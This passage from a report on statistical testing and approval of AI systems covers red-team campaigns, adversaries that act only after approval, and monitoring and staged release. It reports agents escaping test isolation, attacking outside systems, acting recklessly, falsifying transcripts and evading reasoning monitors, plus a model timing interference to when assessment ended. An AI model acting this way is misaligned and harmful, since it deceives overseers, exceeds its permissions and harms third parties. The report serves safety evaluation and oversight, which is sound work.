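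Red-team findings break the assumption of independent draws. A tester who discovers a weakness and uses it ten more times turns a type seen once into a type seen 11 times. The estimate then falls, although the team has learned nothing about other weaknesses. Merging narrow types into broad ones has a similar effect.

Using campaigns as the unit avoids the problem of repetition. If ten independent campaigns find 14 types between them, and six of those types turned up in only one campaign each, the next campaign should find about 6/10, or 0.6, new types. A developer can compare that with the cost of the campaign. The estimate applies only to campaigns of the same kind, not to one run by a team with different skills.

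Nobody yet knows what a typical discovery curve for language models looks like. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of known failure types grows with the logarithm of the number of failures examined. If so, going from 100 examined failures to 200 would reveal as many new types as going from 200 to 400. Each new type would take more failures to find than the last, and the search would never finish. The paper presents this as an assumption because no one has yet measured the curve within one fixed deployment.

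### An adversary that waits for approval

All these methods assume that the system will behave after approval as it did in the test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) analyses the case where an adversary with access to the system does nothing until the test is over. The adversary can be an outsider who tampers with the system's inputs, so the model itself need not be deceptive.

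Let *H* be the number of unchecked tasks after approval, *v* the failure rate when the adversary interferes, *p* the rate otherwise, and *c* the chance that the test approves a system nobody is attacking. The expected number of extra failures is:

*H* × (*v* − *p*) × *c*

Suppose an adversary waits until a system is approved, then interferes and raises its failure rate from 1% to 50%. If the test approves 95% of unattacked systems and 1,000 unchecked tasks follow approval, the adversary causes about 466 extra failures on average. A stricter test doesn't reduce that number unless it also approves fewer good systems. In one of Singh's settings, ruling out a failure rate one percentage point above the reference rate would take about 23,000 trials instead of the 40 available, and the adversary could still wait until after approval to interfere.

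The formula applies only if the adversary behaves exactly like an unattacked system during the test and sees that approval has happened. It also requires that nobody can revoke the approval or cut off the adversary's access afterwards.

Singh tested the idea on a simulated banking assistant. The system passed its assessment in all 48 runs, and Singh then compared two four-task continuations of each run, one with interference and one without. The assistant broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks with interference, but in none of the 191 completed tasks without it. In a simulation of two cooperating robots, an adversary that waited for approval caused the robots to receive commands that brought them too close together in 34 of the next 36 episodes, though the simulation didn't measure collisions.

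The adversary did not need to see the approval directly. In another experiment, a language model controlled the interference and received only unreliable hints about whether the assessment had ended. Its average estimate of the probability that the assessment was over was 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. There were 2.07 violations per eight tasks, compared with 1.41 when the controller's hints were random. This increase is less certain than the others because it could disappear if tasks with unclear outcomes are counted unfavourably.

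Singh's live monitor permanently stopped the system once failures became too frequent to be consistent with the expected rate. It reduced average violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks, even though the adversary knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. It raised no false alarms in 48 runs without interference. Part of the reduction came from stopping work, since the system completed only about 12 of the 24 tasks. Among completed tasks, the violation rate fell from 50% to about 31%. Such monitoring limits the total damage from repeated failures, but it can come too late if the first failure is a catastrophe. A developer facing such an adversary should still keep part of the red-team budget for after release.

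### Breadth against depth

Testing more categories of failure with the same budget leaves fewer trials for each. Singh reanalyses the robot results under different plans for 40 trials and shows that this can sharply change the conclusions. A category counted as a clear failure only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was above the lowest failure rate that a run of the same length with no failures could have ruled out.

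| Categories tested | Trials per category | Most clear failures the data could show | Total trials needed to show any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 14 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 28 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| 8 | 5 | 0 | 64 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 80 |
| 16 | 2 | 0 | 128 |

With two categories, the robots failed in 20 of 20 trials in one and 18 of 20 in the other, so both were clear failures. With eight categories, each got five trials, and even five failures could not have met the standard for a clear failure, because the interval would have started at 48% and the threshold was 72%. The threshold rises with the number of categories partly because each category also gets a smaller share of the permitted error.

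Singh cautions that this limit applies to one way of reporting results, not to what the trials can detect. Five failures in five trials would still be strong evidence that the failure rate was above the expected 22.5%, since the chance of that happening at the expected rate is only about 0.06%. The narrow plan does leave six of the eight categories untested. The developer also has to choose the two categories before seeing the results, because choosing them afterward could make almost any system look better or worse.

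A sensible compromise is to begin with a cheap, broad search that isn't meant to support any statistical claim, then run independent campaigns on the hazards that matter most. The report should list any omitted categories as untested. Otherwise, an approver may mistake a narrow test for evidence that the whole system is safe.

### People and automated testers

Automation makes in-depth testing much cheaper. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compared methods on GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model, with a fixed number of queries. The automated search found more failures than manual testing, covered more categories and gave more reproducible results. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) also reports that automated attackers find more weaknesses than people do across several benchmarks, faster and at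 lower cost.

However, a benchmark covers only the harms and situations its designers chose. According to the same note, the harms that benchmarks miss are concentrated in languages other than English and in use outside Western countries. An automated tester can win every benchmark without testing in those areas. This is a good reason to spend part of the budget on people who know the languages and settings where the system will be used, even if they find fewer failures per hour.

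Repeated runs of an automated campaign with new random seeds are also less independent than they seem. Suppose the program finds 90% of unsafe systems on average, but 5% have a flaw it can't find with any seed. Three clean campaigns would then divide the odds that the system is unsafe by about 15, instead of the 729 expected if the campaigns were independent, and more runs would never raise that factor to 100. A different program or a human team would be a better use of the money.

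Automated testers usually rely on another model to judge which answers are harmful. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) warns that a measured success rate may reflect the judge's weaknesses instead of the tested system's. If the judge overlooks the failure in a third of successful campaigns, the weapons hazard needs six clean campaigns instead of three. If the judge raises a false alarm in 40% of otherwise clean campaigns, a clean result is still equally strong evidence, but a safe system's chance of passing all three falls from 73% to 16%. People can correct false alarms by checking the reported failures, which are usually few. To catch overlooked failures, they must read a sample of the answers that the judge considered harmless.

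## Deciding whether to approve, restrict or refuse

By the time of the decision, the approver may have a system that passes most of its limits and fails one. The decision rule has to settle whether good results can make up for a bad one. Under the rule below, they can't:

1. Before testing starts, the approver signs and dates a document that fixes the deployment, the hazards, their severity classes and every limit.
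2. The average criterion passes if the upper bound on expected loss is within its limit.
3. Each hazard passes if the upper bound on its risk is within its own budget.
4. Each worst-case requirement passes if some mechanism enforces it for the whole declared set. One counterexample is enough to fail it.
5. The approver accepts the system only if every item passes.

If the evidence shows that the system exceeds a limit, the approver refuses it or sends it back for redesign. Often the limit lies between the lower and upper bounds, so the evidence doesn't show whether the system exceeds it. The developer can then test more or accept a restriction.

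Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, applied a rule of this kind to an AI agent that runs commands on a computer. A second model scored each command's risk, and a gate refused the riskiest commands and let the agent try something else. The researchers declared in advance that they would approve a gate only if 95% bounds put harm at no more than 25% of tasks and success at no less than 37%. Using records of the agent working without a gate, they could narrow the harm rate only to between 24% and 35% with one proposed gate and between 10% and 45% with another, so they approved neither. After further runs, they rejected the first gate and approved the second.

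If a system must pass a separate test for each of ten hazards, each at 95% confidence, the chance of approving an unacceptable system is still at most 5%, because that system would have to pass the test for a limit it exceeds. However, requiring ten passes makes an acceptable system more likely to fail. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 35% chance of passing them all, so developers may need longer tests than a single limit would require.

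Staying under the limit for one hazard, such as cyberattacks, also doesn't allow the developer to exceed the limit for another, such as weapons. An approver may have good reason to put several hazards under one limit, as the FAA did for rocket launches. But the approver should do so before testing, because someone who can regroup hazards after seeing the results will usually find a grouping that passes.

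### The assistant's result

The assistant's safeguard against serious misuse is allowed to fail in at most 1.4 × 10^-3 of attempts. Its developer runs 3,000 trials and the safeguard stops every one, which gives an upper bound of about 10^-3 on the failure rate. This is below the limit, so the hazard passes. If the other nine hazards have also passed, and the assistant meets the average and worst-case requirements, the approver can release it.

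However, the trials provide no evidence about the assumption behind the limit, that one safeguard failure in ten million leads to a catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe after a safeguard failure | Limit on safeguard failures | Upper bound from 3,000 clean trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-7 | 1.4 × 10^-3 | 10^-3 | Passes |
| 1.4 × 10^-7 | 10^-3 | 10^-3 | At the limit |
| 10^-6 | 1.4 × 10^-4 | 10^-3 | Fails |

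The assistant passes if the chance of catastrophe is 10^-7 but fails if it is about 40% higher, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely. The rule also requires upper bounds, and 10^-7 was a single best guess. An approver who can't rule out 10^-6 should use that figure, and the assistant then fails by a factor of about seven.

The developer could run about 22,000 trials without a failure, instead of 3,000. Even a safeguard with a failure rate one quarter of the new limit would have only about an even chance of passing this test. The developer could instead cut serious misuse attempts from 36,500 a year to about 5,000. It could also add a second safeguard that stops at least 86% of the attempts that get past the first, as long as it tests the second on those attempts.

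An untested assumption can therefore decide the result, however carefully the developer tests everything else. The approval document should list each such assumption with the value at which the decision would change. Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect with their first gate. When they assumed that each refusal ended the task, the harm rate was 24.45%, which at face value was just under the 25% limit. In live runs, where the agent could try again, the rate was 28.8%.

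### When the benefits are large

A strict rule can block a system that would do far more good than harm. Suppose the assistant's medical advice prevents 1,000 deaths a year and a catastrophe would kill 100,000 people. With the less favourable figure of 10^-6, the upper bound on the misuse risk is 3.65 × 10^-5 catastrophes a year, or about four expected deaths. Refusing the assistant would then avoid at most about four expected deaths a year, but allow 1,000 deaths that its advice would have prevented.

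The usual reply is that the developer can reduce exposure without withdrawing the whole system. For example, the developer might give detailed answers about dangerous biology and chemistry only to users whose identity and work it has checked. If that cut serious misuse attempts to one-seventh and medical benefits by 2%, the assistant would stay within its risk budget and still prevent 980 deaths.

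This reply depends on how well the restriction separates dangerous uses from valuable ones. If the developer can't tell them apart and simply serves a seventh as many people, the assistant prevents about 140 deaths instead of 1,000. The restriction might also reduce the risk by less than planned, because determined attackers will try hard to be among the users who remain.

The objection is serious where no narrow restriction exists. The cap can be defended because the estimate of four deaths depends on the same untested figure, and would be 365 if that figure were 10^-4 instead of 10^-6. An approver who still thinks the cap is too strict should raise it openly for all comparable systems and then reassess the assistant, because a private exception would make the cap ineffective in the cases it was meant for.

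### Tests expose people too

Extra trials can also cause harm. Testers often turn off safeguards to find out what a model can do, so each run may be more dangerous than ordinary use. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR cautions that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and that these agents were often unreliable.

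Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 of the company's own test runs. In six of them, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but developers run such tests many thousands of times. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it available.

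A later search found a fourth incident, from January 2026. All four happened in environments built by the same partner, so they had a common cause. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, but in September it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. In a simulated version of the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

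AISI's *Incident Report* states that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests, with some safety filters off. The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two challenges, with no known harm, according to its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company has since cut live web access for internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

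An approver should therefore treat a test plan as a small deployment with its own hazards and limits. The assistant's 22,000 trials equal 60% of the number of serious misuse attempts in a year. They add little risk if the assistant's answers stay inside a sealed system, but they should count against the yearly budget if it has live tools.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to check that the test environment is isolated before each evaluation, write the permitted targets into the prompt, run a monitor that can end the test, and confirm that each task has a solution. METR found that the OpenAI agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks by mistake, which supports the last precaution.

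### Releasing in stages

A staged release starts with limited exposure and expands as evidence accumulates. Waymo does this with driving software by capping mileage. OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models first to selected partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

The assistant's budget shows how much testing each stage needs. If each safeguard failure has a 10^-6 chance of causing a catastrophe, the budget allows five safeguard failures a year regardless of the number of attempts, so more attempts require a lower failure rate.

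| Serious misuse attempts a year | Permitted failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 12,000 |
| 36,500 | 1 in 7,300 | 22,000 |

The developer already has enough trials for the first row, so it could start there and continue testing. Real use would help it check the number of attempts, which was also an assumption. If the first stage produced 1,200 serious attempts in a month instead of the expected 400 or so, the developer would have to restrict access further before considering expansion.

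A good record in the early stages of a release may be weak evidence about misuse by strangers, because selected companies are less likely than the public to attack the system. A small audience may also have a more dangerous product. For example, Anthropic gives its partners Claude Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards it puts on its generally available models.

Staging also depends on the developer's ability to take access away. In June 2026, Axios' *They screwed us* reported that Anthropic had revoked a global telecom company's access to its Mythos model after the White House raised concerns about the company's ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A developer can revoke access to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. It should therefore meet the limits for full exposure before publishing them.

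### Near misses and triggers for withdrawal

An operator can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether its estimates were right. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, healthcare and industry collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. For the assistant, a near miss is an attempt that gets past the safeguard but hurts nobody. At the budget's limit, near misses happen five times a year and a catastrophe happens once every 200,000 years.

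The operator could plan to return to the previous stage if the safeguard fails three times in one month. If the safeguard fails exactly as often as the budget allows, this will happen in fewer than 1% of months. If it fails ten times as often, there is a 79% chance that the operator will have to go back in the first month. That chance falls to about 35% if the operator notices only half of the failures, so the operator also has to measure how many it misses.

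Monitors can miss failures for the same reason that the model commits them. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. Its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. Records can also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face attack, though only on a small scale.

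The operator should fix each trigger and its response before release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad month.

| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| Any breach of a worst-case requirement | Turn off the affected function at once, because the mechanism that should enforce the rule doesn't work |
| Three safeguard failures in a month | Return to the previous stage and retest |
| More misuse attempts than the current stage allows | Restrict access until the number falls |
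| The safeguard stops working | Stop answering risky questions; at the first stage, nine hours without it would use up the year's budget |

Companies can also learn from near misses at other companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. It wants companies to track such incidents systematically, with independent researchers leading or reviewing investigations of the worst. A failure rate can't be calculated from the 44 cases, because nobody knows how many other incidents went unreported or how many runs the 44 came from.

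### Months without a catastrophe

Half a year without a catastrophe is too little evidence to confirm a company's deployment decision. By the rule of three, it gives a 95% upper bound of six catastrophes a year, which is 1.2 million times the assistant's misuse budget.

Six months without a catastrophe also barely distinguishes a good system from a bad one. A system that causes a catastrophe on average once in 10,000 years has a 99.995% chance of getting through six months without one. For a system that causes them a hundred times as often, the chance is still 99.5%.

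METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on its own in ways that enable a catastrophe. METR agreed, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Such a record is reasonable evidence against the hypothesis that a model often causes serious trouble, but very weak evidence against the hypothesis that it does so once in a thousand years or is waiting for an opportunity.

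A lack of known incidents also does not mean that none happened. The fourth case in Anthropic's review involved an early version of Opus 4.6 during testing in January. Anthropic did not find it until August, after METR's review in March.

### When a change needs new approval

An approval covers the system that the developer tested. Zhao and colleagues studied how much old evidence remains useful after a change to an AI agent. They replay each recorded task under the new rules until the new system would act differently. If it never would, the old result still applies. If the new system would stop at that point, the developer can count any harm that had already happened and treat the task as unfinished. If it would continue differently, the developer can't tell from the records what would happen next.

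In that last case, the developer can restore a saved copy of the environment from the point of difference and run only what follows. For the two gates, this reproduced live harm rates to within 1.5 percentage points. Given the existing records, it took about half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to reach both decisions. The records must show when harm occurred. Without that detail, the lowest harm limit the researchers could certify for another gate rose from 6.4% to 15.9%, because they couldn't tell whether the gate would have acted in time.

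Replacing the model was much more disruptive. The new model reproduced none of 99 recorded tasks, so the old records could not be used to draw conclusions about it. Telling an agent about the gate also changed its behaviour and made it abandon more tasks than predicted from the records. When two agents worked in turn on the same files, the rate at which both broke the rules was four times the product of their separate rates.

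| Change | What the old evidence still supports | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| More users | The failure rate per attempt, if the new users behave similarly | A new calculation of yearly risk |
| A gate that stops more tasks | Most results, if the records include the timing of harm | A replay of the records |
| A gate that lets the agent try again | Results for tasks it would not have interrupted | New runs from the point of interruption |
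| A new tool or permission | Results that don't depend on it | A new hazard list, then tests of the affected hazards |
| A new model | Little or nothing | Full approval |

These experiments used one family of open models, and the harm rates ranged from about 3% to 29%. Replaying old records can't reveal catastrophes too rare to appear in them. The method also assumes that nothing else has changed, an assumption that fails if a supplier updates a tool or model without changing its name. An operator should therefore record the exact version of every component and treat an unexplained change as a reason to reassess.

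Chen (2026) proposes in *Institutional Red-Teaming* that approval should cover a particular model in a particular setting and carry a duty to monitor it. In the paper's experiment, groups of three AI agents played a game in which they had to contribute enough to a common fund. Chen changed only the rule for which agents were eliminated if contributions fell short. This changed the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model, and no rule was safest for all seven models. The game is too artificial to predict the size of such effects elsewhere, but the results support Chen's proposal.

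Developers can apply the same discipline to repairs. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to the environments in which it trains its models for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, and each one its staff repaired had to pass certification again before returning to use.

### Faults to look for

Someone reviewing an approval can find many errors by comparing dates and definitions, without repeating the tests.

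| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| Reclassified severity | A hazard moves to a milder class after a bad result, with no new evidence about its consequences |
| Limits moved after results | The limit is newer than the test, or sits just above the measured bound |
| Safeguards counted twice | The same filter reduces both the number of attempts and the failure rate |
| False independence | The developer multiplies two failure rates but never tested the second safeguard on cases that beat the first |
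| Estimate used as a bound | The report gives a failure rate of zero after a clean run |
| Diluted exposure | The failure rate covers all requests, although few of them could cause the harm |
| Missing tests | The report leaves out failed or abandoned runs |

A reviewer can easily count a safeguard twice. Suppose the assistant faces 36,500 serious misuse attempts a year, and its account checks stop 90% of them, leaving 3,650 to reach its content filter. If the developer measures the failure rate of the checks and filter together, that rate already includes the effect of the checks, so multiplying it by 3,650 instead of 36,500 understates the risk tenfold.

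A change of class or limit is sometimes legitimate. Anthropic was right to take a more serious view of its test incidents after studying them further. Lowering a severity class can also be justified if the developer has reduced the possible damage, for example by adding a payment ceiling. The approver should then start a new assessment under the new class and keep the old result on file.

A conclusion can also go further than its evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion. An approver who requires adequate evidence for each item would have to count this one as unproven, although that doesn't mean the risk was high.
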